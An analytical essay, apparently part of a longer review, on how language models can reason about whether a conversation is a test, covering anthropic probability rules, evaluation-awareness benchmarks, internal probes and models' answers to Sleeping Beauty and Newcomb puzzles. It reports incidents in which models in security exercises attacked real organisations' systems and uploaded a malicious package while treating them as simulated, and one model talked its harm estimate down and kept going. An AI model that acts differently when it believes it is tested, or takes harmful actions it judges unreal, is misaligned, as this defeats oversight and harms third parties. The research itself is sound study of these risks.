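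Replaying a prompt can reverse this conclusion. Suppose testers run one prompt in 500 of their 1,000 tests, and real users send the same prompt five times. A model that receives it should be 99% sure it is in a test. In every other context, a test becomes less likely, because only 500 tests remain. A model that sees the exam-style cue should now assign a 0.4% probability to being in a test, down from 0.8%.

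The anthropic rules give different answers only when the number of replays is uncertain. Suppose testers toss a coin and run a prompt once if it lands heads and 5,000 times if it lands tails. One real user also sends the prompt in either case. Under SIA, the probability of a test is 99.96%, because the tails world contains far more conversations with this prompt and so gets most of the weight. Under double halfing, heads and tails each keep a probability of 1/2. The probability of a test is 1/2 given heads and nearly 1 given tails, which averages to 75%. SSA also gives 75% if its reference class is the conversations with this prompt, but close to 99.96% if the class is millions of the model's conversations.

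A trained model cannot easily learn what share of all its interactions are tests. Its training is a poor sample, because developers set up nearly every reinforcement learning episode as an exercise. A model that generalised from those episodes would conclude that it is almost never in real use.

### Tokens, conversations, copies and personas

The share of tests also depends on whether one counts conversations or tokens. Suppose real conversations average 1,000 tokens and tests average 20,000, because many tests are long programming tasks. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are tests, they make up 0.1% of the conversations but about 2% of the tokens.

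This difference disappears once a model uses its whole context. Each conversation passes through a given context only once, so the number of predictions made from that context equals the number of conversations that reach it. Length is then evidence like any other cue. If every test reaches token 15,000 but only one real conversation in 1,000 does, the model's credence that it is in a test should be 0.1% near the start and about 50% at token 15,000.

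The choice of training loss can reintroduce the difference. Suppose tests are twenty times as long as real conversations, and developers train a model to predict at every token whether the conversation is a test. If they sum the loss over tokens, the model learns to put the probability of a test at 0.1% near the start of a conversation. If they average the loss within each conversation, each token in a test has a twentieth of the weight of a token in a real conversation, and the model learns to put the probability at 0.005%.

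Even a careful count of running copies leaves unclear which thing is asking whether it is in a test. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) is about which of the things associated with a language model, if any, we should regard as a mind. Hardware is a poor candidate, because one server can process many conversations at once, and successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California. A server may be handling a test and a real request at the same moment, so "am I in a test?" has no single answer for it. The model as an abstract function has the same difficulty, since somebody is nearly always testing it somewhere.

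The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that too little connects successive forward passes (the computations that each produce one token) for anything to persist through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a network stores intermediate results for every earlier token and uses them at each step. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions.

They also tested whether these stored results affect what a model says. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious, and altered the stored results for its own messages without changing the text. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original results and a "language model" all ten times with the altered ones. So what a model says about its situation depends on traces of its earlier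 states as well as on the transcript. An early judgement that "this is only a test" might persist in the same way, though they didn't test that.

The most natural unit for this question is what Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of hardware. They consider it a strong candidate for what counts as a mind, but add two others based on personas, the broadly coherent characters that a model can adopt. The first is a stretch of a single conversation in which one persona is active. The second is whatever in the model produces that persona, in every conversation where it appears.

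Suppose that half of the 1,000 tests push the model out of its usual assistant persona into a second one, and that 1% of the 999,000 real conversations do the same. The second persona then appears in 500 tests and 9,990 real conversations, so it should assign a 4.8% probability to being in a test. Counting conversations gives the same figure if the model can tell from the context that its persona has changed. But if a mind spans all the conversations in which its persona appears, it is in 500 tests and 9,990 real conversations at once. For that mind, 4.8% is the share of its activity spent in tests, and there is no further fact to be uncertain about.

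*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models have a self, defined as the ability to distinguish what belongs to one's own role in a conversation from what comes from elsewhere. The researchers placed the same text in the model's own message, a user's message and a system message, and compared the network's internal representations. In 13 of 25 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the representation of the model's own message was distinct from the other two. Seven of the 13 could also identify which messages were their own. When asked who had written a message, one of these seven, Qwen3.8-27B, identified its own messages as its own with a probability of 0.77, and misidentified user or system messages as its own with a probability of no more than 0.07. The researchers eliminated this recognition in all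 six models they tried by editing a few directions in the representations.

A self of this kind exists within one conversation, which fits counting by conversation. But it can't help a model tell a test from real use, because the internal mark that separates the model's words from the user's would be the same in a real conversation and in an exact replay.

Everyday language doesn't make clear whether a question put to a model is about the model or the current conversation. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan observes that a model's "I" sometimes refers to the current conversation and sometimes to something beyond it. If someone asks a model "Are you being tested?", "yes" may be true because the model is being tested elsewhere, even if this conversation is real use. Researchers who want a probability they can score therefore need to ask whether the current conversation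 is a test.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests when asked. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a real task or measured performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

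Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest.

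AUROC measures discrimination, which is whether tests get higher scores than real conversations. It doesn't measure calibration, which is whether about 80% of the conversations that a model considers 80% likely to be tests are in fact tests. A model that gave every test a score of 0.9 and every real conversation 0.8 would have a perfect AUROC while badly overestimating how often it is in a test.

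AUROC also doesn't depend on how common tests are. The exam-style cue, present in 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations, has an AUROC of 0.85 on its own, higher than most of the 12 models. In a collection with the benchmark's mix, 91% of the transcripts with the cue would be tests. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, only 0.8% of those with the cue would be. The cue's AUROC is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from an AUROC of 0.89 what a model should believe in ordinary use.

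Li and colleagues chose AUROC because a question that mentions testing may make models say "test" more often. AUROC doesn't change if the question raises all scores without changing their order. In one of their side experiments, six models judged only real coding conversations and gave an average score of about 0.5, which suggests that scores do run high. The identity of the model that had written the replies explained 11% of the variation in these scores, although writing style is weak evidence of whether a conversation is a test. The benchmark also depends on models answering honestly, which nobody has checked.

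### From detection rates to credences

Hit rates and false-alarm rates are more useful for estimating a credence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report both for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They gave complete transcripts to separate copies of the model, which correctly classified 98.9–100% of the tests in each category and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. They also used a monitoring program to search the model's own reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. The program found them in 1.20–26.80% of samples from alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

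The next table combines these rates with two assumed shares of tests.

| Evidence | In tests | In real use | Credence if 1 in 1,000 is a test | Credence if 1 in 20 is a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style cue (invented) | 80% | 10% | 0.8% | 30% |
| A copy of GPT-5.2 answers "test" | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 1.8% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2's reasoning says it is being evaluated | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% | 6–60% | 78–99% |

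If tests are rare, a detector that misses almost none of them still justifies only a 1.8% credence that a flagged conversation is a test, because it also flags one real conversation in 19. In real use, models' unprompted statements that they are being tested are much rarer than these false alarms, so they are better evidence of a test. The figures for these statements treat all tests as alignment tests. Williams and colleagues found no such statements in their capability tests, so the credence would be lower if the tests included both kinds.

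Many of the detector's false alarms came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. Whether messages from the first group are false alarms depends on the definition of a test, because a user who asks a riddle to gauge the model's cleverness is testing it, even though no developer will score the answer.

Williams and colleagues also studied tests that copy real use much more closely. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next reply. In these tests, all three measures of awareness, including one for reasoning about oversight, were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

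A model in such a simulation can't improve on the base rate, because its context looks like an ordinary message that could equally have come from a current user. The context comes from an older model's conversation, and a user will probably never send that exact text to the new model. A reasoner who knew every text that users have sent could therefore be sure that this is a test, but the new model doesn't have that knowledge. If there are 100,000 simulations and 100 million real conversations of the same kind, it should assign a 0.1% probability to being in a test.

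### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

A model can recognise a test from what it asks or from simulated surroundings that look wrong. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of awareness at the UK AI Security Institute. They collected records of the institute's staff using a coding assistant, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in a simulated environment. When they showed models one transcript of each kind and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

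The models did much better when the task itself was unusual. In some scenarios, an assistant inside an AI company had an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The models often explained that such high-stakes situations were more typical of tests, which is sound reasoning if users rarely ask for such work. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and this kind of task appears in 1% of tests but only one real conversation in a million. A model given such a task should then put the probability of a test at 91%. If AI companies start giving their models this work, and it appears in one real conversation in 10,000, the probability falls to 9%.

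Souly and colleagues conclude that suspicion based on the task may be unavoidable. They add that this matters less if the same tasks occur in real use, because the tasks would raise the same suspicion there. The model would overestimate the chance that it is in a test in some real cases, but its behaviour in the tests would still be representative of its behaviour in real use.

Models also raised the possibility of a test unprompted. The Opus 4.5 preview did this in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% without it and 36.3% with it. These figures overstate how often models believed they were in a test, because the count included hypothetical and uncertain remarks. Models often mentioned a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

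### Looking inside the network

A model may also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in the internal activations of six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it is talking to a real user and the other telling it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations between paired prompts to get a direction, then scored other prompts by their activations along it. At each model's best layer, this score separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7.

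The internal score hardly predicted what the models wrote. A judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and the correlation between the internal score and the judge's was below 0.19 at every layer of every model. For four of the six models, random directions did at least as well. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, models mentioned being evaluated more often, so the direction can influence what a model says.

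Heidari and colleagues found that the distinction between tests and real use was already present in the base versions of two Olmo models, and that fine-tuning on example conversations strengthened it. This is unsurprising, because ordinary text contains both exam questions and casual messages. It also suggests that the probe may detect the style of a benchmark question instead of the model's belief about its own situation.

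An AUROC, whether from a probe or from spoken answers, does not measure the model's credence, meaning how probable it thinks it is that it is being tested. If the probe's direction encodes a credence, its value should be higher when a prompt says that half of all conversations are tests than when an otherwise identical prompt says that one in 1,000 is. Even then, the belief might not affect what the model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work from the same year in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and other work in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

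### One model's attempt at the calculation

In *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, Phelps (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 for its credence that the conversation was an evaluation. The exchange is a single anecdote, but it shows how a model may calculate this credence and where it can go wrong.

The model started with a prior of 5–10% that it was in a test. It treated the question itself as the strongest evidence for a test, since ordinary users rarely ask a coding assistant to separate its beliefs into priors and likelihoods. It treated the realistic surroundings, including files with notes on the user's past computer problems, as evidence against a test. Its final estimate that it was in a test was 35%.

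Phelps then asked how the answer would change in other circumstances. The model gave 0.65 if the user had an Anthropic email address, 0.55 if the files were missing, and 0.10 if the question had come after 20 turns of ordinary debugging. Phelps also pointed out that testers may run such a prompt thousands of times while ordinary users send it about once, and asked what "naive SIA" would imply. The model guessed how many tests and ordinary uses occur per year, arrived at odds of about 1,000 to 1, and gave 0.999. It rejected this figure because the calculation counted every use of such a prompt, when it should have counted only uses with this particular context. Its final answer was 0.45.

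The correction is right, but the label is wrong. Under SIA, you count only observers who share all of your evidence, and you don't need a reference class. The 0.999 figure comes from ignoring the files and the rest of the context, and doing so isn't part of any anthropic rule.

The numbers are also less consistent than the model's answer described. Removing the files raised its credence in a test from 0.35 to 0.55, so the files had reduced the odds by a factor of only about 2.3. But the context has to reduce the odds by a factor of more than 1,000 to bring 0.999 down to 0.45. If the files account for most of that reduction, the credence without them should be close to 0.999, not 0.55. The prior matters just as much. Moving from 5–10% to 0.35 takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 5 to 10. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, the same evidence would support a credence of at most 1%.

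Phelps sees the final answer as the model finding and correcting a flaw in its own reasoning. That may be so, but the follow-up question had already suggested the base rate was too low and invited the model to admit it had been underconfident. One conversation can't show whether the argument or the invitation changed the model's estimate. There is also no clear correct answer to score the estimate against, since a writer probing a model for an article is arguably testing it.

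### When real systems looked like a simulation

In 2026 several Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. An outside company had built cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

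Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its alignment assessment of these incidents and a fourth. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their own statements.

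The assessment looked most closely at Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each output it had received, without the surrounding context, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies called 79% of the outputs real. During the incident, the model had clearly described new evidence as real in only 1% of its steps, treated it as simulated in 72%, and not addressed the question in 27%.

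Part of this gap is reasonable because the model had been told that it was in a simulation, and such statements are nearly always true. The gap is also based on comparing answers to a direct question with remarks the model happened to make. A second case, involving an unnamed research model, allows a fairer comparison because that model spent a long time working out whether its surroundings were real. It classified 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a fresh copy classified 66% of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

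Enough evidence should still overcome a strong prior. Suppose one such prompt in 20,000 is wrong about internet access, and each realistic output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Fifteen independent outputs would then make the real internet more likely than not. The outputs weren't independent, because a perfect copy of the internet would produce all of them. But the research model adopted the hypothesis that it was in such a copy, which should have started with a very low probability because nobody is likely to copy the whole internet for one exercise.

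Other results are harder to explain by a reasonable prior. In one follow-up, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing given that probability, it called the number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%, although the question contained no new evidence about the target. Anthropic also asked at many points whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model had decided to upload the package, and later fell almost to zero. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm in a note it was told was private (27%) than otherwise (13%).

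A model's estimate of the chance that a target is real matters, even when that chance is small, because attacking a real target could do far more harm than finishing an exercise does good. Suppose an attack has a value of 1 if the target is simulated and −100 if it is real. With a 5% chance that the target is real, attacking has an expected value of about −4. At 1%, the gain and the loss almost cancel, and below that the attack looks worthwhile. A model that lowers its estimate from 5% to 1% without evidence can therefore lose a clear reason to stop.

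Mythos 5's actions didn't closely follow its stated beliefs. When Anthropic edited the record to include stronger signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often. It gave up uploading by its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Interpretability tools, which translate internal activations into words, found signs of "this is real" at 19% of the steps where the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic considers this weak evidence of unspoken doubt, since the tools can produce false output.

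### Training a model to be uncertain

Well before these incidents, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) proposed that researchers learn to instil "self-indication uncertainty" in AI systems. A system with this uncertainty takes seriously that it might be a copy in a simulation or a test. Critch and Krueger hoped that a powerful system that can't rule out being in a test will also behave well in the real world.

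A model's uncertainty about whether it is being tested is justified if developers often run tests that it cannot distinguish from real use. Telling it the true share of tests would not remove that uncertainty. If developers run few such tests, training the model to think a test is likely would give it a false belief, which it might lose as it learned more about how people use it.

The incidents also show that belief in a test can have the opposite effect from the one Critch and Krueger want. A system that expects its overseers to judge its conduct has a reason to be careful, but a system that thinks its surroundings are fake may see no one it could harm. The effect depends on what the system thinks the test is for. The research model stopped its attack in every replay when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when the statement said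 that the internet was simulated.

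## What language models answer to self-location puzzles

Most language models answer the Sleeping Beauty problem with 1/3. These answers are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence about how a model predicts or chooses, because its training data includes the debate about the problem.

### Two polls and a survey of philosophers

In early 2026 a forum user asked seven leading models for their "personal" answers to Sleeping Beauty and Newcomb's problem, and for their confidence in each. The models were ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3, Grok 4 and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven answered 1/3 to Sleeping Beauty and took only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

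The user ran this informal test only a few times, and used personal accounts for Claude and ChatGPT, where saved preferences might have affected the answers. Anonymous repeats gave about the same results, but the confidence figures were unstable. ChatGPT reported higher confidence about Sleeping Beauty than about Newcomb's problem in one response and lower confidence in two others. Claude sometimes switched to the double-halfer answer, with 55% confidence, after the user gave it a series of posts defending that position and led it through the argument.

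A larger poll asked 39 models the Sleeping Beauty problem, up to five times each. The reported shares were 87% for 1/3 and 10% for 1/2, which would be about 34 and 4 models. The models that answered 1/2 include Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024. If each model has an 87% chance of answering 1/3, seven independent models will all do so 38% of the time, so the unanimous result in the smaller test adds little to the poll.

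The poll compares the models with professional philosophers, and its percentages for the philosophers agree with PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*. But it lists 1,779 philosophers, which is close to the total for the whole survey. Only 429 answered this question, and another 702 skipped it or said they didn't know the issue well enough.

| Group | 1/3 | 1/2 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 models | 87% | 10% | 3% |
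| 429 philosophers who answered | 28% | 19% | 54% |
| The 199 of them who chose 1/3 or 1/2 | 60% | 40% | |

The main difference between models and philosophers is that models pick a number more readily. Over half the philosophers who answered were undecided, held another view or rejected the choice, while hardly any models did any of these. Among those who picked a number, 1/3 was the more common answer in both groups, by three to two among philosophers and by about nine to one among models.

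### Newcomb-like problems

Researchers have studied models' views on decision theory more carefully than their views on self-location. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice gives information about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, do. The set, now called DTBench, has grown to 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. They ask, for example, what a given theory recommends. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box.

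In the 2024 results, more capable models were more likely to favour evidential decision theory (EDT) over causal decision theory (CDT). Later tests showed the same pattern. In one 2026 analysis, the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT was 0.8 across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's.

These correlations don't show that skill at decision theory leads models to reject CDT. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts the attitude as well as capability does, so anything else that changed between releases, including the training text, could be the cause. Most of the attitude questions also don't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Anthropic's index of conceptual reasoning, published in August 2026,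 excludes the attitude questions, so a model's score on it doesn't show which theory the model prefers.

The forum user also cut the possible prize in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini became much less confident. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok still chose one box. Qwen declined to give a personal answer this time.

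Sticking with one box here is a mistake under EDT as well as CDT, unless the model assumes a nearly perfect predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential reasoner values one box at 0.99 · $1,001, or about $991, and both boxes at 0.99 · $1,000 + 0.01 · $2,001, or about $1,010. One box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated values close to these, and Grok still took one box. The user thought that a model that refused to switch was reasoning from principle, but it seems more likely that the model was repeating a familiar answer.

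### Do models repeat the majority view?

By Ackermans's count, most published positions on Sleeping Beauty are thirder, so a model that simply gave the most common position would answer 1/3. Models sometimes cite the literature as a reason. One example is in Opper's *眠り姫問題で正しいのは1/2か1/3か?* ("Is 1/2 or 1/3 correct in the Sleeping Beauty problem?"), published by a website that lets several models vote on a question and read one another's arguments. Nova Pro changed its vote after reading the other models' arguments, and mentioned that philosophers and probability theorists widely support 1/3. Three of the six votes were for "yes", but this means little because the only options were "yes" and "no". GPT-5.4 voted "no" but wrote that neither option stood for a number.

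The models' answers to Newcomb's problem are harder to explain this way. In the 2020 survey, 39% of philosophers took both boxes and 31% took one. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% took both and 21% took one. A model that followed expert opinion would take both boxes. The models' answers may instead reflect the views of people who discuss decision theory on internet forums, or whichever view has the most text written about it, which may not be the view with the most supporters. Researchers could count the arguments for each answer in an open training corpus and compare the totals with the replies of a model trained on it, but no one appears to have done so.

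There is some direct evidence that expert opinion affects models' answers. In another informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem when asked normally, but took one box when told to ignore the philosophers' consensus and think about its own position. A poll on Sleeping Beauty could use the same two prompts. If the models are deferring to the literature, the share of 1/3 answers should fall with the second prompt.

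Comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions would be a better test. The probability a base model assigns to "1/3" after a neutral statement of the puzzle roughly reflects how often writers give that answer in similar documents. If the fine-tuned version says 1/3 much more often, fine-tuning caused the increase. No published test appears to make this comparison for Sleeping Beauty.

### Is 1/3 just easier to work out?

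In the Sleeping Beauty problem, one of the three possible awakenings follows heads, so counting awakenings gives heads a probability of 1/3. Lewis's argument for 1/2 needs a principle about what counts as new evidence. A model that reasons in words might therefore reach 1/3 first and stop there, without having any view about self-location.

The standard wording of the Sleeping Beauty problem can't distinguish a plain count of awakenings from SIA, because plain and weighted counts give the same result when the coin is fair, but altered versions can. In the next table, "plain count" means treating every possible awakening as equally likely whatever the coin's bias, and "recited" means repeating the famous answer. SSA uses Beauty's awakenings as its reference class.

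| Version (credence in heads) | SIA | SSA | Double halfing | Plain count | Recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Five awakenings after tails | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Two awakenings after heads, one after tails | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Coin lands heads 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The same coin, and she learns it is Monday | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

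The biased coin is the most useful version because the answer under SIA is far from the answer under a plain count. Adding the question about Monday distinguishes SSA from double halfing.

Opper has published one disguised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. The questioner tosses a coin, then asks the model for the probability that it landed tails, once if it did and twice if it landed heads. The model has no memory between askings. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised Sleeping Beauty "in disguise" and answered 1/3. Another model also got 1/3, by multiplying the probability of each result by the number of askings, as SIA requires.

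That is better reasoning than a plain count, but the disguised puzzle is a flawed test because a model could pass by reciting the famous answer. The disguise swaps heads and tails in both the story and the question, so the thirder's answer is still 1/3. If the question had asked for the probability of heads, the thirder's answer would have been 2/3.

Models do better on other probability puzzles when the wording is familiar. *How Reliable Are LLMs* (2026) tested eight models and found an average accuracy of 0.96 on standard problems and 0.59 on problems designed to trigger misleading intuitions. Performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers replaced the usual formulations with disguised ones. A similar fall on self-locating puzzles would suggest that models recognise Sleeping Beauty more often than they solve it. But no published study appears to have tested current models on a systematic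 set of altered versions like those in the table.

### Does training reward the answer?

After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further on human preferences and on tasks with automatic scoring. Raters might prefer 1/3 because it sounds more sophisticated than 1/2, or one-boxing because it sounds cooperative. This is a conjecture, since nobody has published raters' judgements of answers to these puzzles.

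But reinforcement learning can change what a model says about decision theory. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator lost 1 point and the defector gained 2. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

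Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. A defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so it scores 16/15, or 1.07. A cooperator faces 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores −1/15, or −0.07. Defection scores higher in any mixed group, although each answer scores 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. The scoring changes one answer while holding the others fixed, as a causal reasoner does.

The training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and only 2 moved the other way. The researchers chose the set-up to make the effect easy to produce, so the size of any such effect in ordinary training is unknown.

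This is the best evidence so far that a scoring rule can change a model's answers to abstract questions, but it doesn't explain why models are thirders. It also makes their one-boxing more puzzling, since this kind of training favors two-boxing. A direct test would train two copies of one model on simulated awakenings, summing the loss for one copy and averaging it within each episode for the other. The earlier calculations show that the trained predictions should differ. Researchers would then ask both copies the textbook question in conversation. If the copies still give the same answer, the loss has changed how they predict without changing what they say. No one appears to have run this experiment either.

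### Or is it good reasoning?

The models might agree on 1/3 because it is correct and their reasoning leads to it. The two exceptions named above fit this explanation, because they are older and weaker than most models in use in 2026. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and newer models were also trained on newer text, which could explain the difference instead. Philosophers don't agree on the answer, so there is no accepted solution to check the models' reasoning against.

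Researchers can still check whether good arguments influence a model more than bad ones do. *How Reliable Are LLMs* found that misleading suggestions in the prompt reduced every model's performance, by up to 34%. So when Claude occasionally switches to double halfing, it could be responding to a serious argument or giving in to a persistent user. To find out which, researchers could give separate copies of a model equally long arguments for 1/2, for 1/3 and for an answer that no rule supports, such as 1/4. A model that reasons well should sometimes accept the first two and nearly always reject the last. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

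None of the four explanations has been adequately tested. I would guess that the published majority and the ease of counting together explain most of the 1/3 answers, because both favour 1/3 and neither requires anything that models are known to lack. The case for good reasoning would be much stronger if models applied the same rule to puzzles where it is less popular.

### From Beauty to the Presumptuous Philosopher

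A model that answers 1/3 because of SIA should also accept SIA's less attractive consequences. Researchers could test whether a model does by changing Beauty's story one step at a time. They could start by adding awakenings after tails. With n of them, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for two awakenings, about 0.1% for a thousand and about one in a trillion for a trillion. They could then replace the awakenings with different people who have the same evidence, and finally replace the coin with two theories of the cosmos, which produces the Presumptuous Philosopher problem. SIA applies in the same way throughout, so a model that starts at 1/3 and ends at 1/2 has either abandoned the rule or never used it, and the step at which its answer changed would suggest why.

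Simulation arguments allow a similar check. Suppose a coin decides whether a laboratory runs 99 simulations of a person or none, and neither the real person nor the simulated ones can tell which they are. Under SIA, the world with simulations has 100 times the weight of the other, so the probability of being simulated is 99/101, or 98%. SSA, with these people as its reference class, and double halfing both leave the two worlds equally likely, so the probability is half of 99%, or 49.5%. A model that gives the thirder answer of 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty but answers "about 50%" here is therefore inconsistent.

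The Doomsday argument is less useful for identifying which assumption a model uses. SIA and double halfing both leave the probability of a small total population unchanged, and a model could also reject the argument by repeating one of the many published objections. Only accepting the argument while answering 1/3 to Sleeping Beauty would seem clearly inconsistent, and a wide reference class could reconcile even those answers.

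There appears to be no published test comparing current models' answers about Sleeping Beauty with their answers about the Presumptuous Philosopher, the Doomsday argument or simulation arguments. There seem to be no results at all for the models released in late 2026. The closest evidence is the conversation in which Claude Opus 4.7 estimated its chance of being in a test.

Phelps argues that asking what a model can infer about its own situation is more informative than asking whether it is conscious, because some of the inferences can be checked. But most of the published inferences don't depend on an anthropic rule. In Phelps's *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, one model had instructions on how to answer questions about advertising. It inferred that the product's designers expected users to be suspicious of ads, and it labelled this an "ordinary"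 inference. The label is right, because the instructions support the conclusion no matter how many copies of the model exist.

### Do thirding and one-boxing fit together?

The seven models' combination of answers seems to conflict with the sure-loss results, which pair thirding with CDT and halfing with EDT. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes how Shaw went further in 2013, arguing that in one game the halfer decides correctly and the thirder wrongly under either decision theory. But whether a thirder who takes one box is inconsistent depends on the reason for taking it.

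- A causal thirder can take one box if it thinks it may be the predictor's simulation of the real chooser.
- An agent that follows the best plan made in advance will take one box too. It can say 1/3 when asked for a credence, but that number plays no part in its bets.
- An evidential thirder takes one box because the choice is good evidence about the prediction. This agent is open to a sure loss on bets in Beauty's experiment.

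An FDT agent treats its choices at both awakenings as a single choice. If it also gives tails a credence of 2/3, it counts the second awakening twice, as the evidential thirder does. It avoids this only by using the probabilities it had on Sunday.

Armstrong's coupon pays £1 on tails at each awakening. If the price is 75p and the agent values total winnings, the evidential thirder buys the coupon, while the causal thirder and the agent with a plan refuse. A poll could add this question to the usual two to help tell these agents apart, but none of the published polls seems to include it.

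The available answers suggest that models favour FDT. The forum user also asked about the smoking lesion, a puzzle in which a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself does no harm. CDT and FDT recommend smoking. EDT, in its simplest form, recommends abstaining, though many of its defenders dispute this. Six of the models chose to smoke, Kimi with low confidence, and Qwen again declined. The researchers in the Kimi experiment also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory, and each model named FDT in all 100 of its answers.

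A model that names a theory may not apply it. FDT recommends taking one box in the standard problem, yet Claude Fable took both boxes in the informal test when the prompt didn't tell it to ignore philosophers. The two tests used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the model, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on a single question.

Coherent answers can also be misleading. A model might combine thirding with one-boxing because it associates both with a certain kind of writer, without having derived either from the other. In one experiment, researchers had seven models reproduce the individual views of 277 professional philosophers, and views on different questions were much more strongly correlated in the models' versions than among the philosophers themselves.

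### Stated beliefs and behaviour

A stated credence of 1/3 would be easier to interpret if models' stated probabilities generally predicted what they do, and in ordinary cases they often do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could explain all 16 responses.

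When Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number from some of the most capable models' responses and used it to predict others, they ranked 80–95% of pairs of outcomes correctly. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of this number, especially in the stronger models. Weaker models were less predictable, and their responses to different kinds of prompt were often on inconsistent scales.

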